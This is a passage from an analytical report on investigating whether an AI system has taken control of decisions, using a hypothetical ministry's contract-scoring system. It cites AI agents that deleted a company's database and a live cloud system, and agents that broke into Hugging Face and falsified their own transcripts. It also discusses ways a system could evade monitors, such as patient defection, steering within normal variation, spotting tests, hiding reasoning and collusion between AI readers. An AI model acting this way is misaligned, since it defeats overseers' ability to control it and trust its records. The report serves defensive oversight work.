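In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) refines Ferguson's view with another case. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, ran into a login problem during routine work. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database and backups in about nine seconds. The agent broke its written safety rules, but the key allowed the deletion and nothing required a second approval. Brinsa concludes that instructions and access are separate layers of authority, and that people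 supplied both. Leaving a key in a file is arguably different from giving it to the agent, but the company could have prevented the damage either way.

The law doesn't fit these cases well. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes US Senate subcommittee testimony by Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, who agrees that agents' actions are not independent of the people who create them. But the main US hacking law applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer, and in an incident like the one at Hugging Face there may be no such person. Consumer protection law may cover more, and the FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

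Responsibility and cause are different questions, though. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite they neither wanted nor ordered, and a company could likewise be fully liable for a system that pursued a goal of its own. Ferguson's principle can settle who should pay without establishing why the system acted as it did, but preventing a repeat requires knowing the cause. If Firm A wins because the ministry chose a bad target, fining the model's developer would still leave the firm with 45% of the contracts.

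## How can an adversary defeat detection and attribution?

The tests that could explain Firm A's success assume that nobody has tampered with the ministry's records or is trying to mislead its investigators. A hidden principal would have good reason to do both, and so might an AI system with a goal of its own. An adversary has four possible targets:

| Target | What happens to the evidence | In the ministry |
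|---|---|---|
| The trace | It disappears, or looks like ordinary activity | Somebody deletes the log entry for the change to the scoring rules |
| The link to an actor | It survives but points to the wrong party, or to nobody | The log shows only a clerk's password |
| The investigator's judgement | It is complete, but investigators misread it | Every award to Firm A comes with convincing reasons |
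| The will to act | Investigators read it correctly, but nobody does anything | The ministry can't award contracts without the system, so the minister shelves the finding |

An adversary can defeat an investigation by making it fail at any one of the four points. Some attacks affect several points at once. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified parts of their own records, which removed a trace and could have misled whoever read the rest.

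### Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018 a piece of malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It compromised hundreds of computers, took down internet access and interrupted broadcast feeds, according to Dawn. The security firm Cisco's research group examined the code in Talos' *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer?* and found clues that pointed in three directions:

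- **North Korea.** The malware looked for a file called evtchk.txt. An offshoot of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, had used the name evtchk.bat in an attack on a bank in Bangladesh. Both pieces of malware also destroyed large files by wiping only the first 4,096 bytes.
- **China.** The security firm Intezer found that 18.5% of the code matched a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a group linked to China. A function for generating encryption keys had previously appeared only in the malware of another such group, APT10.
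- **Russia.** The malware stole passwords and spread through networks much as NotPetya had in June 2017, and several governments blamed NotPetya on Russia. It also contained parts of a published attack tool that NotPetya had used, but never ran them.

Some of these clues may not have been planted. APT3 had built its tool from a program that anyone can download, so the overlap could be ordinary reuse. The Lazarus file names and wiping method were public too, so anyone could have copied them. Talos couldn't tell whether the unused attack code was a trap or a feature the programmers never finished.

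CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from a NATO-affiliated research centre, recounts that within days, research teams had found features associated with all three countries. Talos complained that many people had been quick to blame particular groups on weak evidence. Others held back, including Recorded Future, whose *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* suggested that such a mixture of clues might itself be a false flag, meant to dilute the evidence and confuse researchers.

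Kaspersky then found what looked like much better evidence against Lazarus. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record, the Rich header, in most programs they build. It lists the tools and versions used to build the program. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to the one in a piece of Lazarus malware, which suggested that the same people had built both on the same system.

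Kaspersky has given two versions of how it reacted to the match. In *The Olympic False Flag*, its researchers tentatively concluded from the match and other similarities that Lazarus was responsible. On Securelist, the firm's research blog, they wrote that the match had seemed "too good to be true" and felt like a false flag from the beginning. Hindsight may have influenced the second version. But the researchers had worked on an infected server at a hotel near the Games, where the attackers' methods and apparent motives didn't fit Lazarus, so they checked the header against the program it was supposed to describe.

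According to the file's header, the programmers had used Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's software. But the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when that version came out, and it began with startup code that only the 2010 version produces. When the researchers rebuilt almost the same program with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header. Somebody had therefore copied the Lazarus header into the file.

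Kaspersky's researchers also found a copy of the malware with its real header instead of the forged one. Somebody in France had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning service on 9 February, the day of the attack. Its timestamp, if genuine, shows that the attackers built it less than two hours after hitting the hotels. They had removed a 60-minute delay before the computers shut down. The researchers thought the attackers had been in a hurry and forgotten to fake the header.

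This proved that somebody had tried to frame Lazarus, but did not show who. On 15 October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six Russians over this and other attacks, and prosecutors identified them as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). Vitaly Kamluk, a Kaspersky researcher, had therefore been too pessimistic when he said that attribution was "getting impossible", as reported in The Japan Times' *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat* (2018).

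When the department announced the charges four days later, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) also blamed the GRU and said that its hackers had tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese. SecurityWeek reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had "high confidence" that the GRU's Unit 74455, also known as Sandworm, was responsible. Moscow has repeatedly denied such accusations. The two governments' agreement is good evidence, but probably weaker than two independent findings, because close allies share intelligence.

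### Why one contradiction can be enough

A forger has to make every feature of the evidence fit the false story, because an investigator can choose which features to check. ITPro's *Kaspersky* quotes Kamluk as saying that, as far as his team knew, nobody had used this kind of evidence for attribution before. The attackers expected someone to find it and counted on the forgery being very hard to prove. Kamluk compared them to a criminal who leaves someone else's DNA at a crime scene.

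Suppose a forgery has 20 features an investigator could check, and the forger has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The forger has only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right, but an investigator who checks just three will miss the forgery 86% of the time. The large number of features therefore works against the forger only if investigators keep checking after they have found an answer they like.

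The contradiction in Olympic Destroyer was unusually strong because no ordinary use of Microsoft's tools could have produced that header with that program. It destroyed the header's value as evidence against Lazarus but didn't clear up the rest of the confusion. An adversary who only wants to create doubt doesn't need the clues to be consistent. Clues that point to three countries at once make investigators suspect a trick, but here they also kept Talos from naming anybody. Talos warned that a guilty government could even support its denials by quoting researchers who had blamed somebody else, which could weaken the will to act.

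### When the suspect has permission to be there

The makers of Olympic Destroyer had to break in and install their own software, which gave Kaspersky something to examine. The ministry's AI system already has lawful access to all the bids and is meant to rank them. If it favours Firm A, there may be no stolen password, malware or forged header to find.

An AI system still needs computing power, so records of computing use could expose an agent running without permission. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing, including who ran each task and on which model, to verify that they have slowed their research. They argue that a basic version would not be robust enough, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. In a company with 100,000 specialised processors, 6% would be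 6,000. Even the most demanding models can run on about 72, so many copies of an unauthorised agent could run within that margin.

This approach also does little against a system the ministry has authorised, because ranking Firm A too high takes no more computing than ranking it fairly. Payments are easier to trace. If a person is behind the system's preference, that person has to benefit somehow, and a payment usually leaves a bank record.

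Records that the system can't alter are useful, just as the scanning service's copy of Olympic Destroyer was useful because the malware's makers could no longer replace it. In the ministry, each bidder keeps its own copy of its bid. If the system told officials that a rival needed 14 months for a job when the rival had offered to do it in ten, the rival's copy would expose the change. But the rivals' copies won't reveal a problem if the system reports every bid accurately and scores Firm A too generously.

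#### Steering within normal variation

Generous scoring can be hard to see in any single file. If honest evaluators often differ by three points out of 100, two extra points for Firm A won't look strange, although an average over many files may reveal them. A system that steers very few decisions is harder to detect. *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* calls this "patient defection." The system does almost nothing wrong while it waits for an opportunity with a large gain and little chance of being caught.

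Suppose an auditor rechecks a random 100 of the ministry's 2,000 files. If the system has steered 40 awards, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one. If it has steered only one, the chance is 5%, and the auditor must still recognise that file as suspicious. The ministry can improve its odds by checking all of the largest contracts as well as a random sample of the others, because a patient system has the most to gain from steering the largest.

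It can also use tests that the system can't anticipate, for instance by mixing bids with swapped names into the normal workload. A test like this works only if the system can't tell it from real work, since a system that recognises a test can behave well until it ends. Real bids with a few details changed are therefore safer than invented ones.

#### Good reasons for every decision

A language model can write a sensible justification for almost any bid near the top of a list. An official who reads one file may find nothing to object to, even if the system chose the winner first and the reasons afterwards. An auditor can learn more by comparing the reasons across files. A system that applies one rule throughout will mostly be consistent, but a system that favours Firm A has to justify choosing it without contradicting what it wrote about other firms. For example, it might write in March that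 a record of late delivery outweighs a 5% saving, and then in June, when Firm A has the record of late delivery, that the saving matters more.

Keeping up a deception over a long text seems difficult for current models, though it is apparently getting easier. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, described by the Chinese news site ifeng, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

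Contradictory reasons are also weaker evidence than a forged header, because honest models and honest officials often contradict themselves. The auditor would need to check whether the contradictions tend to favor one side. If 30 of them involve Firm A's bids and Firm A gains in 27, carelessness is a poor explanation, but a bias the model picked up in training would still be a good one.

### Using AI to investigate AI

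Two thousand files form almost two million pairs, too many for anyone to compare the reasons by hand. The ministry would probably use another AI system, much as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack used a model to read transcripts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) notes that using one language model to watch another is now common.

Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a concern the institute had already raised in May. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews and concludes that current methods for auditing models, monitoring them and investigating incidents rest on foundations that are likely to erode without effective intervention.

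An AI reader can fail because it has the same blind spots as the system it is checking, because it accepts that system's account too easily, or conceivably because the two are colluding. A second reader helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two independent readers each miss 10% of the altered files, together they miss 1%. If the second is a copy of the first, it will tend to miss the same files, and together they will still miss close to 10%. A model from another company should do better than a copy, but probably not as well as an independent reader, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text.

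The ministry could measure how reliable its reader is by altering 50 files in known ways, mixing them with untouched ones, and counting how many altered files the reader finds and how many false alarms it raises. If the reader finds 45, its catch rate is 90% for the kinds of tampering the ministry thought of, but unknown for other kinds. People should also check a random sample of the files the reader called harmless, because any tampering it missed will be among those files. For simple questions, such as whether the price in the system's summary matches the price in the bid, an ordinary program is safer than an AI model because persuasive text in the files can't change its answer.

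### A model of the contest

If people need AI to oversee AI, their success depends on whether the AI systems they use are trustworthy. *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, expresses this problem as a set of equations. It divides the AI work that goes into building future AI into two kinds. Cooperative work helps improve oversight and tends to produce cooperative successors. Uncooperative work produces successors that are harder to oversee or correct. In the model, humans and cooperative AI develop ways to detect misbehaviour, while uncooperative AI develops ways to evade detection. Growing automation also makes misbehaviour harder to see, even if nobody tries to hide it.

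The share of misbehaviour that monitoring covers depends on the balance between the two sides:

coverage = detection methods ÷ (detection methods + sources of evasion)

observed misbehaviour = actual misbehaviour × coverage

The central case uses these assumptions:

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour today | 2.5% | Tests and monitoring by AI companies |
| Coverage today | 50% | Loosely related studies, with a range of 30–90% |
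| Actual misbehaviour today | 5% | 2.5% divided by 50% |
| Cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative AI | About 6% | Chosen to fit today's rates |
| Ability of each pool to reproduce itself | Equal | No strong evidence either way |
| Advantage of evasion over detection | 2 to 1 | A judgement that evaders have more at stake |

With these values, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, above the 10% that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. Monitoring about three times as much or fixing known problems about six times as fast would keep it below 10%. Faster fixing has a limited effect because developers can fix only the problems they have detected.

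The 25% depends too heavily on the model's assumptions to serve as a forecast. In *Can we build an early warning system*, the model's creator calls its predictions "not at all robust" and reports that uncooperative AI would take over completely if it were only 3–4% better at reproducing itself. The central case also assumes that all of today's misbehaviour is the kind that spreads to later models, although almost none of it does so now. If only a tenth spread, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%. EleutherAI adds that the equations are reliable only while cooperative AI is far stronger, and its analysis does not cover gradual disempowerment.

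EleutherAI also examined what observers can learn from the misbehaviour that monitoring catches. It ran the equations many times with different assumptions, and 35% of the runs ended well. In some runs, observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's at the point where AI contributed as much to AI development as people did. Of those runs, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the others. A falling rate of observed misbehaviour is encouraging but only weak evidence of a good outcome, because for every good run there was a bad one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely.

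The second formula shows why, whatever the uncertain values are. If actual misbehaviour doubles from 5% to 10% while coverage halves from 50% to 25%, observers see 2.5% both times. A sudden rise is harder to hide because new uncooperative systems need time to develop better ways of evading detection, and observed misbehaviour should go up in the meantime.

EleutherAI mainly proposes keeping old models and testing them again with newer tools. An old model can't adapt to a test that was invented after it went out of use. If each new set of tools finds more misbehaviour in the same model, the earlier audits missed some. If the count levels off, later tools may have found nearly all of it. EleutherAI sees the rising pattern in Anthropic's published results, where scores for misaligned behaviour tend to go up when Anthropic re-tests the same model with a newer version of its audit. But a commenter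 on the early-warning essay pointed out that a more sensitive test may also raise more false alarms, so auditors have to track those as well.

The ministry could do the same with a frozen copy of its scoring system and the files from its first year. The answer might come three years late, after the last trained evaluators had left.

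## How confident could a finding of AI control be?

A minister who reads that the scoring system "may have" taken control of some awards can't tell whether the investigators mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance. Intelligence agencies have long had the same trouble with their own readers. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives American analysts seven grades of probability and two permitted wordings for each. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.)

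| Probability | Wording | Alternative wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The directive distinguishes the probability that a claim is true, such as the claim that the system controls the awards for medical equipment, from analysts' confidence in that estimate. Confidence depends on the reasoning behind the estimate, the amount and quality of the source material, and how well the analysts understand the subject. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse the two.

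Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, explain the difference with a coin. An analyst can be highly confident that the chance of heads is one in two, because examining the coin more closely would hardly change the estimate. An investigator who has just arrived at the ministry might also say 50%, but only because they have so little information, and the next document could move the estimate to 10% or 90%.

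Professionals also confuse confidence with probability. A 2007 American intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme defined both terms properly but then, by Friedman and Zeckhauser's count, used "confidence" 19 times in its main findings to say how probable something was. It reported "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme, so readers had to guess whether the chance of a restart was nearer 20% or 60%. Assessments are still often vague despite the directive. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of them says that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework, and calls it "restrictive and cumbersome".

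For the ministry, a finding in this style might read: "It is unlikely (about 38%) that the system controls these awards. Our confidence is low, because most of the evidence comes from one log." The number helps because "unlikely" covers everything from 20% to 45%. Under the directive, analysts should also state the assumptions a judgement depends on and say what new evidence would change it.

### Adding up the evidence

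Suppose investigators look into who decides the ministry's largest contracts and find three indicators. Each has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system has control than if it doesn't.

| Indicator | Illustrative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Officials sign most awards without opening the bids | 5 |
| Nobody has changed a shortlist for a year | 3 |
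| Awards go through even when an official has noted an objection | 4 |

A ratio of 5 would be right if, for example, officials signed unopened bids in 50% of the ministries that AI controls and 10% of the others. Nobody has measured such rates, so all the ministry's numbers are illustrative. The investigators also need a prior, meaning the probability of control before they saw any of this evidence. Suppose it is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

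1/99 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 60/99

Odds of 60 to 99 equal a probability of 60 ÷ 159, or about 38%. Three fairly good indicators have made control 38 times more probable, but that probability is still in the range Directive 203 defines as "unlikely."

The multiplication works only if the indicators are independent. If all three come from one activity log, a single software fault or someone planting evidence could have produced them all. In the worst case, the second and third indicators add nothing to the first, and the odds rise only to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. Separate logs wouldn't make the indicators fully independent, because officials who never open the bids are unlikely to change a shortlist, whatever made them stop reading. The true probability is therefore probably between 5% and 38%.

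Doubts about a log's reliability also limit how strongly even its most incriminating entries can support a finding of AI control. If faults or forgeries would produce these patterns in the logs of 2% of the ministries that AI doesn't control, the likelihood ratio for the whole log can't exceed 50 (100% ÷ 2%), however many entries suggest control. The log alone then can't raise a 1% prior probability of control above 34%. A record from an unconnected source would help more than many more entries from the same log.

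The prior matters just as much, and investigators have the least evidence for it:

| Illustrative prior | After three independent indicators | If only the first counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 38% | 5% |
| 10% | 87% | 36% |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers a little help with the covert agent route. METR assessed AI agents inside leading AI companies on three points: their ability to launch a "rogue deployment" (a group of agents that operates without people knowing about it or allowing it), their reasons for doing so and their chances to do it. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small deployment but lacked the means to make it highly robust. The events of July 2026 support METR's concern. However, the plausibility of a rogue deployment doesn't establish how often one happens, and evidence about agents inside an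 AI company reveals little about a ministry that has slowly handed over its decisions. Investigators would do better to publish results for several priors than to defend one.

### What silence proves

Often the investigators' only evidence will be that a monitor has raised no alarm. Suppose the monitor would raise an alarm in 60% of the ministries that AI controls and in 5% of those it doesn't. If AI controls 10 of 1,000 ministries, the monitor catches six and raises about 50 false alarms among the other 990. It stays quiet in about 944, of which AI controls four. Silence therefore lowers the chance of control from 1% to about 0.4%. With a weaker monitor that catches only 10% of cases and has the same false alarm rate, silence lowers the chance only slightly, to 0.95%.

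Both results sound reassuring mostly because the prior probability of AI control was low. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 99% of the ministries. Axelsson (1999) made the same point about software that looks for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Where break-ins are rare, there is nearly always no intruder when there is no alarm, however bad the detector is.

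A year without an alarm might be only slightly better evidence than the first month alone, because a system that evades the monitor in January will probably evade it in February by the same means. If the better monitor instead had an independent chance of catching the system each month, twelve months without an alarm would cut the probability from 1% to about one in three million.

The 60% figure is also uncertain, because investigators can test a monitor only on kinds of control they have thought of. An expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues suggested that an AI system's goals might be so alien that nobody would think to watch for their effects.

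Outsiders also have to consider that someone may have suppressed an alarm. Until the companies in METR's assessment approved the use of their confidential information, they could withdraw without any public notice. They had no right to approve the final text, but METR acknowledges that any company could have left partway through for any reason. If ministries suppressed half of the better monitor's alarms, true and false alike, a member of the public who heard nothing should lower the probability of AI control only from 1% to about 0.7%.

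### How small a shift could the ministry detect?

A system that steers only a few awards might never set off an alarm, so investigators would have to look for a difference in the averages. Suppose large firms win 50% of contracts when officials work without the system's scores and 55% when they see them. The ministry assigns contracts to the two groups at random. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of this size if it is real, and it accepts a 5% chance of reporting a shift that doesn't exist. The number of contracts needed in each group is roughly

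n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45] ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The test needs about 3,120 contracts across the two groups, which would take a ministry that awards 2,000 a year more than 18 months to collect. By then the ministry might have new suppliers, a new minister and an updated model.

Detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many contracts, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift. Detecting a move from 50% to 52.5% would take more than six years. Sixty cases in each group were enough for the sealed-choice test only because the effect in that example was so large, at 75 percentage points.

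Shifts are hardest to detect in the contracts that matter most, because there are fewer of them. If only 100 contracts a year are for things like ports and hospital systems, each group would have 50 after a year. With the same power and error rate, the smallest shift the ministry could detect would be about 27 points, from 50% to 77%. It could pool several years, but a system that moved these awards by ten points might have shaped most of the country's new hospitals before the ministry detected it. Any report of no significant difference should include the smallest shift the study could have detected, much as Eady and colleagues calculated which effects of the Russian posts they could rule out.

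### Which claims could the evidence support?

"The AI has taken control" combines several claims, and investigators can support some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Best evidence | Confidence it could support |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system acted | The operator's logs | High |
| It was a particular model | The model provider's records | High with the records, usually low without them |
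| It acted without authority | Written instructions and permissions | High if they are clear |
| It changed outcomes | A randomised comparison | Moderate to high across many decisions, low for a single one |
| It holds control | Tests of divergence, importance and recovery | Moderate for one class of decisions, low for a whole institution |
| It intends to hold control | Written reasoning, training records and repeated tests | Low |

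The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a claim can be worded to match the strength of its evidence. Wijk and colleagues traced the attack to two OpenAI models but did not rule out a small contribution from others. The attack clearly went beyond the agents' written instructions, but the agents later received assignments from one another on the message board and may have taken these as instructions too. One researcher also noted that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

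Whether an AI system had the authority to act can be harder to judge than what it did or what effect it had. In December 2025 a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was asked to fix a routine bug, decided that deleting and rebuilding the live system was the most efficient solution, and caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues, who describe the case, say that the agent was working as designed. An investigator could be almost certain which agent acted and what it did, and still disagree with the company about whether the agent's permission to fix the bug covered the deletion.

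Evidence that people carelessly approve an AI system's decisions isn't enough to establish that it has gained control through delegation. Bollinger and colleagues cite reports from armed conflicts in which officers approved an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Those reports don't show what the officers would have chosen if they had reviewed the targets properly, or whether the army could have gone back to choosing targets without the system.

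Claims about intent are the hardest to support, even with excellent records. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' transcripts and still wrote only what the attack's main motive "seemed" to be. Under a strict definition, they estimated that at least 20% of the agents clearly wanted to tamper with their own transcripts. Under looser definitions, the estimate was around 50%. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask how such motives arose from a model's training and use.

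Bollinger and colleagues consider methods that track observable behaviour more robust than methods that require analysts to infer an AI system's intentions. An investigator of the ministry loses little by following that advice, because none of the three conditions for control involves intent. A finding that the system decides the hospital contracts, and that nobody can take back control of them, would be just as serious if the system had no intentions.

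### How much proof does each response need?

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the importance of a possibility depends on its consequences as well as its probability. They criticise the analysis of competing hypotheses because it ranks explanations by how well they fit the evidence, which can lead analysts to neglect an unlikely disaster. If there were a 5% chance that an AI system controlled the country's hospital contracts, that explanation might rank last and still deserve a response.

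A simple rule for when to respond compares the costs of the two possible mistakes:

threshold = cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly doing nothing)

Suppose that switching off a harmless system for four weeks costs the ministry $2 million, while leaving a controlling system in place costs $100 million. The threshold is 2 ÷ 102, or about 2%, so even the pessimistic reading of the three indicators, 5%, would justify switching it off. If the ministry had lost most of its trained evaluators, so that a needless shutdown cost $50 million, the threshold would rise to 33%. The same evidence would then justify a shutdown only if the three indicators were close to independent. A ministry that keeps its evaluators can therefore justify a shutdown on much weaker evidence.

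Sanctions, such as freezing a company's assets, need a higher standard because a mistake could ruin an innocent firm, and the government can't undo that by switching a system back on. If a government thought that punishing an innocent developer was as bad as sparing a guilty one, it would need a probability above 50%. It would also need evidence that the developer arranged for the system to control the awards, not just that the system controls them. Finding that the cause was a badly chosen target in the ministry's own scoring rules would clear the developer. Governments can base sanctions partly on secret intelligence, and courts in the United States and the European Union review such decisions without requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt.

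A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is treated as ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%, although courts generally avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt. The defendant would be a person or a company, and prosecutors would normally have to prove what that defendant did and intended. The defence could challenge every log. Intelligence assessments aren't written to support prosecutions, and Directive 203 doesn't apply to purely law enforcement information. An estimated 38% chance of AI control could therefore justify switching off the system even though it would be far too low to convict anyone.

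Lowering the threshold also produces more false alarms, which add up when many institutions use the same monitor. Suppose the monitor for the 1,000 ministries is made more sensitive, so that it catches nine of the ten real cases instead of six, but its false alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%. If each of the roughly 150 additional false alarms leads to a needless $2 million shutdown, they cost almost $300 million in total, about what the ministries save by catching three more real cases at $100 million each.

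That calculation assumes that people keep responding to alarms. In Axelsson's example, a small computer network produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two break-ins. If a detector caught every break-in and wrongly flagged only one record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expects nobody would care when it went off. Intruders can exploit this, and Axelsson notes that the best time to get past an ordinary electronic alarm is during the working day, when staff are used to false alarms.

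A second, more careful test can reduce the number of needless shutdowns. With the original settings, the monitor raises about 56 alarms, six of them real. Suppose each flagged ministry then runs the sealed-choice test, which confirms 80% of real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the others, and that its errors are unrelated to the monitor's. About seven ministries would remain under suspicion, and AI would control about five of them. The chance that AI controls any one of the seven would be roughly 66%, up from 11% after the alarm alone. But the two tests together would miss about five of the ten ministries that AI controls, four because the monitor raised no alarm and one because the second test cleared it.

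## Who could investigate, and what records would they need?

Suppose an auditor uses an AI model to read a ministry's files and finds that an AI system controls its hospital contracts. The legal office uses a model to check the draft finding, and the minister's staff use one to cut it to a page. If all three are copies of the model under suspicion, that model could weaken the finding at every stage before anyone acts on it. This could happen without a plot, because the model might accept its own reasoning each time and describe a serious problem as a minor one.

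AI companies have the same problem of using AI to check AI. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October 2026 that these companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

Investigators can't realistically give up AI tools, but they need at least one path from the evidence to the decision that avoids the suspected system. For example, two evaluators could re-score 50 files by hand in ten weeks, at two working days per file, and give the minister their results on paper. Fifty files are too few to reveal a subtle bias, but enough to show whether the AI reader described those files accurately.

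### What independence would require

Investigators would have to be able to judge a bid without using the system, and their careers would have to be independent of the ministry and its supplier. Bollinger and colleagues recommend teams that combine knowledge of AI, open-source intelligence and the institution. Neither the AI safety field nor the intelligence field currently trains people in all three.

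The team also needs its own computers, a model from a different company, and ordinary software for tasks that don't need an AI agent, such as copying logs to another building every night. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in four other countries advise organisations to consider alternatives to AI agents for repetitive tasks.

Bollinger and colleagues think that sustained funding from outside the AI industry would do more than any other structural change. If the money comes from the government, a ministry under suspicion could cut the investigators' budget. A fee set by law for several years would be harder for the ministry to threaten.

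An investigator who works by invitation sees what the host chooses to show. A fully independent one would need legal powers to stop people from deleting records, to require documents and testimony, and to publish without the host's permission.

### Records to keep before anyone is suspicious

Legal powers can't produce a record that nobody kept. Five kinds matter most:

| Record | Question it answers | Who holds it today |
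|---|---|---|
| Decision logs that separate human from AI contributions | Did the outcome follow the official or the system? | The institution, if anyone |
| A separate identity for each AI agent | Which agent acted, and who gave it permission? | The institution or company running the agent |
| Usage records from model and cloud providers | Which account sent the requests, when, and who paid? | The providers |
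| Model versions and their instructions | Did the behaviour change when the model or its instructions did? | Mostly the developer; the institution may have its own instructions |
| Copies that the operator cannot alter | Has anyone changed the other records? | Often nobody |

A decision log with only the final signature can't reveal divergence. A useful entry would contain:

1. the official's own choice, with the time;
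2. the system's recommendation, the model version and the time when the official first saw it;
3. the final choice, and who or what wrote the reasons for it;
4. any objection that the official raised, and what happened to it.

The ministry could ask for a prior choice on a random tenth of the 2,000 files, since asking for one on every file would remove most of the benefit of having the system. Scoring 200 files by hand takes 400 working days a year, which is the work of about two full-time evaluators, and it would also keep them in practice.

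Giving every agent its own credentials would help with cases like the clerk's password. An entry under the clerk's name would then point to the clerk or to someone who stole the password, though it wouldn't identify the thief. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used other people's credentials, so investigators would have to match identities against the providers' usage records.

The ministry could make it hard to alter its logs unnoticed by computing a hash of each day's log combined with the previous day's hash, and sending the result to parliament's audit office. If somebody later changed an entry from March, the recomputed hashes for that day and every later day would no longer match the ones the office holds. A hash can't restore the original entry, so somebody outside the ministry should also hold a full copy of the logs. Neither measure would expose an entry that was false from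 the start.

Even genuine logs can be useless to investigators. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports a warning from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that log data may arrive too late, lack important details or have unreliable timestamps. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, adds that ordinary incident response doesn't adequately handle AI decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. If an organisation can't tell how far a problem extends, it may have to suspend far more than necessary. A ministry that knew which model version had scored which contracts could suspend one class of awards and continue the others.

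### What the US agencies recommend

In October 2026, after the summer's incidents, three US agencies issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.) The ten practices are voluntary and fall into five stages:

- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
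- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check and secure the monitors themselves.
- **Respond:** collect, keep and analyse evidence, and shut down unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents.
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

Several of these recommendations address mistakes that OpenAI made. The agencies advise companies to restrict communication between agents to intended channels, which would have covered the message board. They also advise companies to verify containment before a restart, which might have kept the agents off the internet after OpenAI's repairs in July. They say companies should assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and should give outsiders a way to report incidents.

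The guidance is less useful for detecting de facto control because it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These actions can include unauthorised payments as well as hacking. But if somebody has deliberately planted a hidden behaviour in the model, the resulting actions count as instructed, so investigators would have to know whether anyone had done this before they could classify the incident. The definition also excludes control gained through delegation, because a system that drafts awards for officials to sign is doing what they told it to do.

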